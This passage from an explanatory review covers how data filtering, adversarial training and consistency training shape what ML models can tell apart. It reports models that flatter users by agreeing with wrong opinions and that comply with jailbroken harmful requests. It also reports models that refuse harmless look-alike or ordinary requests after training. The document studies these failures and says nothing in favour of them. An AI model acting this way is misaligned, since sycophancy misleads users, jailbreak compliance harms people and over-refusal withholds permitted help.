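The repair carried over only partly to other videos. When photographs of real objects moved across natural scenes, the model's accuracy was 12.1 points below the probe's, compared with 0.3 points for simple shapes. Lee and colleagues found that the internal signal for each direction had the same form in both kinds of video but was weaker with natural scenes. Strengthening this signal recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also added a training objective that made the connecting layer predict the object's motion. With this objective, average accuracy over four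 kinds of artificial video was 85.9%, compared with 25.9% for the original model. Without it, average accuracy was 6.6 points lower.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial questions. Combining the fine-tuned language model with the original vision encoder kept all of the improvement on questions about left, right, above and below. Combining the original language model with the fine-tuned encoder gave accuracy 4.1 points below the original model's. This suggests that fine-tuning helped the language model use information the encoder already supplied, although the fine-tuned encoder may also have been a poor match for the original language model.

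A probe takes much less compute than retraining and gives a rough idea of whether retraining will work. If the probe does little better than guessing, the developer probably needs a different encoder. Probes did this poorly on the pasted objects that Speicher and colleagues had trained a network to ignore.

Unused information is a risk when the model is supposed to ignore it. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays computes the score

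s = w·h(x) + v q(x),

where q(x) is 1 if the image came from a particular scanner and 0 otherwise, and v is 0. The classifier ignores the scanner and passes every test of its answers. Now a hospital fine-tunes it on its own patients, most of whose serious cases went through that scanner. Training adjusts v in proportion to the gradient of the loss ℓ,

∂ℓ/∂v = (∂ℓ/∂s) q(x),

which doesn't depend on v being different from 0. If the score is too low for many of the serious cases, the gradient pushes v upwards, and the classifier begins to treat the scanner as a sign of disease.

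This follows from how gradient training works, but Sevetlidis did not test it by fine-tuning the altered classifiers to see how readily they would pick up the extra information. It means that a test showing that a model ignores the scanner applies only to the version tested. If a probe can identify the scanner from the representation, the hospital should repeat the test after fine-tuning, using patients whose condition is unrelated to which scanner they went through.

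## What data filters leave a model unable to tell apart

A data filter removes examples before training starts, so the model usually fails to learn a difference rather than learning to ignore it. A resize step or a poor readout, by contrast, throws away a difference that was present in the data. Developers of language models filter heavily because they train on web pages, many of which contain advertising, repetition or abuse.

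The simplest filter is a word list, which discards any document that contains a listed word. Suppose people use a word as an insult in 700 documents and to describe themselves in 300 others. If the word is on the list, the filter discards all 1,000 documents, and the model has no examples from which to learn either use.

A toxicity classifier scores text for abuse, and developers discard whatever scores above a threshold. If a dataset contains 700 insults and 300 self-descriptions, a classifier that catches 90% of the insults but wrongly flags 60% of the self-descriptions leaves 70 insults and 120 self-descriptions. The model then learns from fewer examples, in misleading proportions. Even a perfect classifier wouldn't solve this, because it would leave 300 self-descriptions and no insults, so the model would never train on the contrast between them.

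Quality filters keep pages that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. They would probably keep an encyclopedia-style article about a word but remove much of the conversation in which people use it. Token-level filters keep the document but hide particular words or phrases in it, so the model learns little about what is hidden.

A model trained without these examples may still learn the distinction from similar words, or from examples that a developer adds later. Counts of removed text therefore measure only how much data was lost. Finding out whether the distinction was lost too requires training a model on the remaining text and testing it.

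### What filters remove from the data

C4 is a large collection of English web text that developers have used to train several well-known language models. Its makers dropped every page containing any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with and without this step. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were, on average, more than three times as long as those that remained. That makes sense, since longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

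When Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. They also used a program that estimates a text's dialect. The list removed 42% of the documents that the program classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The program was trained on tweets, so it may be less reliable on web pages, but the gap is large. They say models trained on the remaining text will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any models to test this.

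Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which C4 comes. They counted how many mentions of identifiable people each filter removed. The table combines their separate figures for Western and "post-colonial" people, weighted by the number of mentions, and adds women's share of the mentions that remain:

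| Filter | Mentions of men removed, % | Mentions of women removed, % | Women's share of the rest, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 21.5 |
| Word list used for C4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 21.2 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 21.4 |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 21.5 |
| profanity-check toxicity classifier | 0.2 | 0.8 | 21.4 |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.4 | 12.4 | 22.1 |
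| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.3 | 33.2 | 24.7 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering makes women more underrepresented. The figures support this for the word lists and toxicity classifiers, although the effect on women's overall share is tiny. The quality filters removed far more text and made women less underrepresented. The one that favours pages resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, removed 44.3% of the mentions of men and raised women's share to 24.7%.

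The two researchers set the quality filters aside because those filters don't reliably remove harmful text. About nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged passed the Wikipedia filter, and 69.3% passed the OpenWebText one. That is a good reason not to call the loss of examples involving men a side effect of reducing harm. But a model trained on the filtered data still learns without those examples, whatever the filter was for.

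The experiment may also understate the effect of the C4 list, because it removed single sentences, while the original C4 filtering removed whole pages. It's also hard to tell from an overall share which kinds of text disappear. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which isn't among the five most common in the sample. Harm filters are at least partly meant to remove such text. The HateBase list is harder to defend, because its five most frequent matches included the phrase "married to".

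Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, followed this with an audit of four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check text while a chatbot is in use. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Because these rates leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they show which filter flagged a sentence more than how often text about a group is removed.

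Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of the text that a guardrail had flagged. For example, one filter had flagged a description of how people scrape a wart to examine it, which a student wanted to keep as health information. But the researchers had picked many of the sentences because the filters and guardrails disagreed on them, so these percentages don't measure the filters' usual error rate.

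The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgements. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.46. Some wanted to remove advertisements for sex work, partly because the advertisements treated sex workers as commodities, while others wanted to keep them, partly because they made sex workers visible. Cases like this have no agreed right answer for judging whether a filter has removed a distinction that matters. The audit, like the two earlier studies of removed text, didn't train a model.

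### When a trained model gets worse at recognising toxicity

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one thing about the training text at a time. To study toxicity filtering, they removed documents that scored above various thresholds on the Perspective classifier. They then fine-tuned the models on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, and tested how well each could tell toxic from harmless text in new examples.

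The models trained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The models best at recognising it were trained on text from the reverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents and keeps the rest. This is direct evidence that the heavily filtered models had partly lost the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text, and fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxic text didn't fully restore it.

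Filtering also leaves less text to train on, which could make a model worse at everything. The strictest toxicity filter left 61% of the data and lowered the average score on unrelated question-answering tasks by 2.7%. But two other results suggest that the kind of text matters more for recognising toxicity than the amount. A quality filter improved recognition even when it removed more than half the data. And in a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues left out one source at a time from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources:

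| Text left out | Share of the data removed, % | Change in toxicity recognition, % |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code and mathematics | 19.1 | +0.2 |
| Academic papers | 12.9 | 0.0 |
| Books | 6.9 | −1.3 |
| OpenWebText | 6.9 | −1.5 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9 | −1.9 |

Removing code cut almost three times as much text as removing books, but only removing books hurt the model. Books and web pages contained the most text that the classifier labeled toxic. The losses were modest. Without Common Crawl, the score on the worst-affected test fell from 88.7 to 85.3. A developer who screens comments with such a model would see somewhat more mistakes, but the model would still recognize insults.

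Filters that have nothing to do with language can also change a model's judgements. In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital from hourly readings of seven vital signs over 24 hours. One common cleaning rule drops any patient with at least 10% of these readings missing or invalid. Gaps often have a medical cause, such as a scan, a procedure or a transfer, so the rule does not remove patients at random. Subedar and colleagues report large effects on the predictions but are inconsistent about the direction. In one passage they say that filters of this type harmed mortality prediction, and in another that this one improved it by making the task artificially easier. Either way, an overall score doesn't show how well the model judges the patients the filter removes.

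### Filtering out knowledge on purpose

A filter can also leave a gap in a model's knowledge on purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weaker filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which let some of them through.

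They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The standard multiple-choice version was a poor measure because always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version, with no apparent loss on subjects outside biology. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material when fine-tuned on about 300 million tokens of it.

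But the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The filter had removed facts but not the ability to read about the subject and find the right answer in a text. An auditor who tests only what such a model remembers would therefore overestimate what the filter has made it unable to do.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove a model's medical knowledge without damaging its knowledge of biology, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They compared discarding whole documents with two ways of filtering single tokens. Loss masking leaves medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the word never appears in the input. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering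 damaged biology less than discarding documents.

The largest model trained with token removal, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding documents instead gave a factor of about 30. The models spanned only about a hundredfold range of computing power, so the figure of 7,000 apparently depends on extending a trend below the smallest of them. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the effect isn't in doubt, since the filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams.

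Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test which differences the filtered models had lost, because a slowdown in learning to predict medical text doesn't show this. The probes separated medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they did poorly at separating words in neurology papers from words in infectious disease papers.

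The two researchers' explanation is that the filtered model separates what it has trained on from what it hasn't. All medical words are unfamiliar to it, so it can tell them from everything else but not from each other. The information may survive in a form that linear probes don't detect, but this is still the clearest case here of a filter that makes a model lose a fine distinction while keeping a coarse one almost intact.

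The coarse distinction is enough for some purposes. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Even with token removal, a developer would probably have trouble training the model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer those about neurology.

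How long such a gap lasts depends on how it is measured. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with actively training a model against medical text. Its largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss, and active suppression raised that to 2.09 million. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, which used different models and filters and counted correct answers instead of measuring loss. A model could quickly lower its loss by learning the vocabulary and style of medical papers and still know few of the facts.

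### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering out biology text seems to do what its designers want, while filtering out toxic text makes models worse at recognising toxicity. Two earlier studies also found that models with safety training sometimes resisted certain attacks less well if developers had filtered harmful text out of their training data. Both studies suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it.

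O'Brien and colleagues propose that this applies to propensities but not to knowledge. A propensity is a tendency that doesn't require precise facts, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests. Knowledge, in their sense, consists of precise facts that come from a small part of the training text. If a filter removes every document that describes a laboratory technique, the model is unlikely to work it out from the rest. But a model trained on text with every insult removed still has the words and grammar to produce one, and lacks the examples that show what an insult is.

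Rathi and Radford give a similar explanation for why their results differ from those on toxicity. Medical terms are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, but most words in a toxic comment also appear in harmless text, so the model can't identify the comment by its unfamiliar words. It has to rely on how the words are used together, and the filter has removed the examples that would teach it to do that.

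The proposal fits the results, but it rests on comparing studies that used different models, filters and tests. The two categories are also less distinct than they sound. Recognizing a coded insult, for instance, requires knowing what the code means, which is a precise fact that may appear in few documents. A toxicity filter could therefore remove that knowledge as thoroughly as a biology filter removes a technique. The neurology result complicates the distinction further because it shows that removing knowledge can also remove the ability to sort cases within a subject.

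An auditor who accepts the proposal would choose tests according to the filter. After a toxicity filter, they would mainly test whether the model can recognise abuse that uses ordinary words, and after a knowledge filter, whether it can separate the safe and unsafe parts of the subject. The auditor would therefore need to know which filters the developer used, but developers often publish only general descriptions, such as the list of broad categories in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

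### Whether scale makes filters unnecessary

If filters create these gaps, the obvious remedy is to filter less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough computing power, the best filter is none at all. They judge a collection of text D by the best result that anyone could get from it,

L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(M, N, D),

where M is the size of the model, N is the length of training and ℓ is the model's loss on test text. Training can go through the same text many times. A small filtered collection can therefore compete with a large unfiltered one until repeating it stops helping.

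They took a random sample of Common Crawl with about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. An English-language filter kept 28.2% of the sample, a filter against repetitive text kept 45.3%, and a rule requiring common words such as "the" and "of" kept 50.4%. Two complete pipelines, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, kept 13% and 2.1%. They then trained models of many sizes on each version for different lengths of time.

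The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. The unfiltered text overtook the filtered versions earlier in larger models.

With larger samples, a model needs more passes through the data before unfiltered text beats RefinedWeb. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through one of 10 billion. Extending the trend to a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. That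 is a long extrapolation, since the full collection is 24,000 times as large as their biggest sample.

Junk text seems to help large models because it still contains some information. When the group added documents with shuffled words, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together. The group expects false statements, such as text that pairs France with Copenhagen, to do harm if they are frequent enough. But a brief search of Common Crawl on four school and university subjects found few documents that contradicted the right answers.

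They also offer a simple mathematical account of why model size matters. The data contain several patterns with strengths σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ …, and a model has room for only r of them. At best, it learns the r strongest, which leaves an avoidable error equal to the sum of the remaining strengths. If the strengths are 5, 3 and 0.02, a model with room for two learns the first two and has an avoidable error of 0.02, while a model with room for all three has none.

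How strongly a model learns a pattern depends partly on how often the pattern occurs, so rare distinctions are among the first that a small model drops. Unfiltered data gives the model a chance to learn them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Average loss is also a poor guide to whether it has. Suppose a distinction matters once in 100,000 tokens, and a model that lacks it has to choose between two equally likely continuations where a better model would be certain. Its average loss rises by

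ln 2 / 100,000 ≈ 0.000007.

The lowest average loss in the 670-million-token experiment was 3.37. A model could have the lowest loss and still confuse an insult with a self-description, so nobody would notice the confusion from average loss alone.

The choice of test text makes this more likely. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over C4, one collection of educational web pages, and one of artificial texts. Unfiltered training text won even on this polished English, which makes their main result more impressive. But if they used the standard version of C4, its word list had already removed many documents in minority dialects from the test. Their filters also selected text by language, repetition and quality, not by toxicity or dangerous knowledge. The study shows that the removed text contains something useful to large models, but not that a model trained on it learns any particular distinction.

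The unfiltered models did better because larger models get more out of the text that filters remove, so the result doesn't show that scale repairs a model trained on filtered text. This would also explain why Rathi and Radford found that the gap in medicine between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. As models grow, most quality filters help less, but a filter that removes a whole subject leaves a larger gap between what the model learns and what it could have learned.

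It's unclear whether this also holds for toxicity, since Longpre and colleagues' results come from models with 1.5 billion parameters. To find out, someone would have to train models of several sizes with and without a toxicity filter, give them the same fine-tuning, and test them on pairs of texts that use the same word, once as an insult and once as a self-description.

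## Whether a wanted insensitivity can be installed without an unwanted one

Developers also install invariances on purpose. They may want an image classifier that classifies images correctly despite faint pixel noise, or a chatbot that answers the same way whether or not the user has stated an opinion. To train such a model, they need a rule for what it should ignore. The usual rules, such as "ignore every change below a certain size" or "ignore every hint", are much cruder than the task requires.

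### Every image within a fixed distance

To make a classifier resist small malicious changes, developers choose a distance ε and train it to keep its answer on every image within ε of a training image. These images form a "ball" around the original. One common distance is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Training tries to minimise

L_ε(f) = average over (x, y) of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of [f(x + Δ) ≠ y],

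where Δ is the change to the image x and the bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. As with augmentation, the label y stays the same whatever Δ does to the picture.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains when this goes wrong. Let ε*(x) be the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class. If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball of radius ε around x contains an image of that other class, and a classifier that labels x correctly and gives the same answer throughout the ball must misclassify that image. A smaller ε avoids this error, but the classifier may then change its answer on images outside the ball that still show the original object.

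Often no choice of ε avoids both problems. Suppose someone can turn a white 3 on a black background into a readable 5 without changing any pixel by more than 0.35. Sliding the 3 sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, a change of 1. A ball of radius 0.4 therefore includes the 5 and excludes the shifted 3. A better distance would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could label an image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

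They tested the argument on handwritten digits with a limit of 0.4. A program altered 100 digits to resemble the nearest example of a different digit, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 37% of the images altered by the program and 88% of those altered by hand.

The group gave these images to a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to match the original label on at least 87% of test images, whatever an attacker did within the limit. It agreed with people on 63% of the automatic images (the paper's introduction says 60%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, where guessing would give about 10%. The 63% overstates how well the classifier recognized changed digits, because it kept the original label on 96% of the automatic images, and most of the automatic images still looked like the original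 digit to people. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it counts the original label as correct even after the picture has become a different digit.

Robustness training seems to cause much of this unwanted insensitivity. On the automatically generated images that people had relabelled, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels 51% of the time and five robust networks 8% to 27% of the time, though some of the five were built to resist other kinds of change. Agreement also fell as the training radius grew. Even a network trained with a radius of 0.2 did worse than the ordinary one on images altered by 0.3 or more, so choosing a small radius doesn't fully solve the problem.

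Standard test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the digits in the dataset are centred and straightened, and few of them resemble the altered ones. A crude feature can also work well on such tidy data. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8, and it still works after changes of up to 0.4. Adding slightly shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained with a large radius still did worse than the ordinary network.

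Tramèr and colleagues used digits because nobody could then train networks to resist large changes on harder images. The limits for photographs are much smaller, such as 8/255 (about 0.03). *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people notice changes of this size far more readily than smaller ones, but people can notice a change and still see the same object. Forced errors are therefore probably rarer on photographs, though still possible. A small change can hide a small object, and Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of strength 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain.

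Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searched for heavily altered photographs on which a network keeps its original answer. On one set of small photographs, the network stayed 100% accurate and almost fully confident, while a separately trained network recognised only 48.5% of the most altered images. A pilot with five people also found a gap. Adversarial training didn't make the search less successful.

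Many of these images no longer show anything recognisable, so the right answer is "can't tell", which the classifier can't give. This failure differs from one where a 3 has become a 5. Borji also found no correlation between resisting small changes and resisting this search, but the search succeeded almost every time, which left little variation to correlate. The network's internal features separated the altered images from ordinary ones, and a detector using those features flagged every altered image until Borji adapted the search to evade it.

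### Training a language model to disregard a hint

In language models, the unwanted sensitivity is often to a phrase in the prompt. Many models agree with a user's stated opinion even when they would otherwise answer correctly, which researchers call sycophancy. Models that refuse a harmful request may comply when someone wraps the same request in misleading text, called a jailbreak.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) treat sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance. Consistency training uses pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a hint or jailbreak wrapping added, and trains the model to respond to the second as it would to the first. The training targets come from the model itself, so nobody has to write ideal answers.

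They compared two versions. The first, called BCT, works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer to the wrapped one. The second, ACT, works on activations, the internal numbers that the model computes at each layer l and word position t. It minimises the average over layers and positions of

‖h_θ(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h_θ are the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The average covers only the ending that the two prompts share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

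Copying the clean activations into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, raised the share of wrong suggestions it resisted from 49% to 86%. ACT, which has to train the model to produce such activations on its own, reached 64%. Across the models tested, the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, with little or no loss on general knowledge questions.

BCT and ACT differed on jailbreaks. BCT reduced the success rate of one set of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But after BCT the model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 88.3% after ACT. Refusing such a request is also excessive invariance, because the model treats two requests alike when they call for different responses. The loss of helpfulness in everyday use is probably smaller, because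 there were only 191 of these requests and they were chosen to be confusing. Irpan and colleagues also say that some other BCT settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less.

They warn that their models might have learned to ignore too much. Their sycophancy experiments couldn't show whether the models had also learned to ignore users' correct suggestions, because every suggestion in the experiments was wrong.

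### What happens to correct hints

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran the missing test in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, comparing BCT and ACT with two newer methods. AttCT matches the model's attention patterns, meaning how strongly each part of the model draws on each word. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

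They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with each method on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Each question began with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", which was correct for 239 of them. On new questions, all four methods reduced how often a wrong hint of this kind made the model change a right answer. The rate fell from 49% to between 9% and 26% in Gemma, and from 56% to between 4% and 35% in Llama.

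To test correct hints fairly, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong without a hint, both before and after training. They then gave it either a hint naming the right answer or a hint naming another wrong one. The figures are the percentage of questions on which the model chose the hinted option:

| Model and method | Correct hint, before and after training | Wrong hint, before and after training |
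|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make models follow correct hints less, and this happened in every training run.

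The training objective explains why. Let p₀(a | q) be the probability that the original model gives answer a to question q without a hint, and p(a | q, h) the trained model's probability when it also receives hint h. BCT draws its target answers from p₀ and minimises the average of −log p(a | q, h). That average is lowest when

p(a | q, h) = p₀(a | q)

for every hint, so the ideal solution is to ignore hints completely. Suppose the original model answers A, the right answer is B, and the hint says B. The training target is still A, and a model that sensibly switched to B would be penalised. Among the 239 questions with correct hints, the target contradicted the hint 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama.

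For this dataset, it is fair to say the model should ignore the hints, since they come without evidence and were right only about 20% of the time in training. But people who suggest an answer in real life are often better informed, and a model that is unsure between two options has good reason to give their view some weight. Consistency training removes that weight along with the undue deference.

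The training also depended heavily on where the hint stood. This table gives the percentage by which each method reduced the following of wrong hints at four places in the prompt. A negative figure means that the model followed them more than before:

| Model and method | Before the question (as in training) | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
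| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

Only RMCT on Llama largely kept its effect after the options. The fairly good results for RMCT on Gemma are inflated because that model had become prone to answering D, and a model that answers D regardless of the hint will seem to resist every hint for A, B or C. With a stricter count that allows for this, the reductions in the last two columns were 18% and 10%.

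The greater initial strength of hints placed after the options doesn't explain the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues compared only hints of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the effect of hints before the options and 17% of the effect of those after them. New wordings mattered much less than new positions. So the models had learned to ignore opinions roughly where they had appeared in training, much as the digit networks that Moskalev and colleagues trained with augmentation had learned to ignore rotation mainly in digits.

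The original evaluations of all four methods used only wrong hints, placed where they had appeared in training. On such a test, a model that ignores every hint at the start of a prompt scores as well as one that ignores only wrong hints. The test would not reveal that the first model also ignores correct hints, or that hints at the end of a prompt still mislead it.

Consistency training also left the mechanism for following hints in place. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry a hint to the answer. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they take without a hint, 60% to 91% of the remaining hint-induced errors disappeared, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. ACT and AttCT seem to change mainly the earlier layers, so that the hint affects those heads less.

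These are small models that had to answer with a single letter, but there is some evidence that larger models that reason first behave the same way. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tang and Khanna in which training equivalent to BCT also made two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters agree less with users who suggested the right answer.

### Deleted words and reversed words

Language models can be insensitive to the wrong things even without consistency training. Users want a model to tolerate typos and missing words but change its answer when a single word changes the task. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested both kinds of edit on 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a public practice site. They altered the problems in up to ten cumulative steps and ran each model's code on the tests for the original problem.

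In one series of experiments that deleted words from the prompt, the models still passed the original tests in 85% of cases after a reported loss of 90% of the prompt. The true loss was probably smaller, because each step, according to the paper, deleted 10% of the remaining words, and ten such steps leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the text.

In another series they swapped single words that should change the task, such as "max" for "min". Passing the original tests then suggests that the model solved the old problem. Only 54% of the outputs failed those tests, which counted as "reacting" to the change. This figure could overstate attention to the change, because broken code also counted as a reaction, or understate it, because some swaps may have left the original solution valid. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models under test, chose the swaps, and nobody wrote new tests for the altered problems.

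Ismailov and Asanova suggest that the models were recalling memorised solutions. The problems are public, and the prompts kept the original function name, which could be enough to identify a well-known problem. When the researchers replaced the name with a neutral word, the pass rate after the deletions fell from 85% to 65%, and the share of outputs that reacted to a swapped word rose from 54% to 66%.

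The function name complicates the evidence for memorisation, though. A programmer who had never seen a problem could work out a lot from the name "longestPalindrome", even with most of the description missing. If the description is changed to ask for the shortest palindrome, a model that follows the name instead isn't necessarily reciting a memorised solution. Unpublished problems, with separate tests for the original and altered versions, would help distinguish memorisation from reliance on the name.

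Models marketed as better at reasoning were no more sensitive to the swaps than their ordinary counterparts. But all six models date from 2025, and models have improved so much at programming since then that these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The study also doesn't show that learning to tolerate missing words caused the models to overlook swapped ones.

### Changing the targets and the training

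If consistency training discards correct hints because its targets do, better targets are the obvious remedy. Gupta and colleagues tried one based on Bayes' rule, which gives a hint more weight when the model is unsure:

target(a) ∝ p₀(a | q) × L(h | a).

L(h | a) is the probability of the hint if a is the right answer. They set it to r when the hint names a, and divided the remaining 1 − r equally among the other options. With r = 0.8 and four options, if the original model gives A 50%, B 40% and the others 5% each, a hint for B raises B to 89%. If the model gives A 97% and the others 1% each, the same hint raises B only to 11%. A model that learned these targets would follow the hint when it was unsure and keep its own answer when it was confident.

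The new targets mostly weakened the training. On Gemma, averaged over all four positions, ordinary BCT reduced how often the model followed correct hints by 38 percentage points and wrong hints by 30. With the new targets, the reductions were 28 and 19 points. With a second variant, which used the answer key to correct the model's wrong targets when the hint was right, they were 24 and 23. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced how often the model followed wrong hints.

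*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward instead. It used reinforcement learning on two-option questions, each with a claim such as "90% of people choose X", which was right exactly half the time. The model earned a reward for correct answers and a penalty for following the claim to a wrong one. Since the claim didn't help predict the correct answer, the model had to work it out.

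The balance between correct and wrong claims matters because, if the claim is always wrong and there are two options, a model can always earn the reward by choosing the other option. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong claims, the model learned to distrust claims in general. When given a correct claim, it kept its original answer 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4% before training. After training on balanced claims, it did so 89.7% of the time.

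With balanced training, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B on 432 test questions rose under both kinds of claim:

| | No claim | Correct claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, % correct | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| After training, % correct | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 |

Part of the improvement is better question answering, since accuracy also rose without a claim. Compared with that no-claim accuracy, a correct claim raised accuracy by about 7 points both before and after training, while a wrong claim lowered it by about 7 points before training and 1 point after. That is close to the selectivity Gupta and colleagues were looking for, but it didn't appear on the 246 validation questions, which came from the subjects used in training. On those questions, the trained model scored 80.8% without a claim, 78.3% with a correct one and 68.7% with a wrong one, so both kinds of claim now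 lowered accuracy. The method needs to be tested on more questions before anyone can call it selective.

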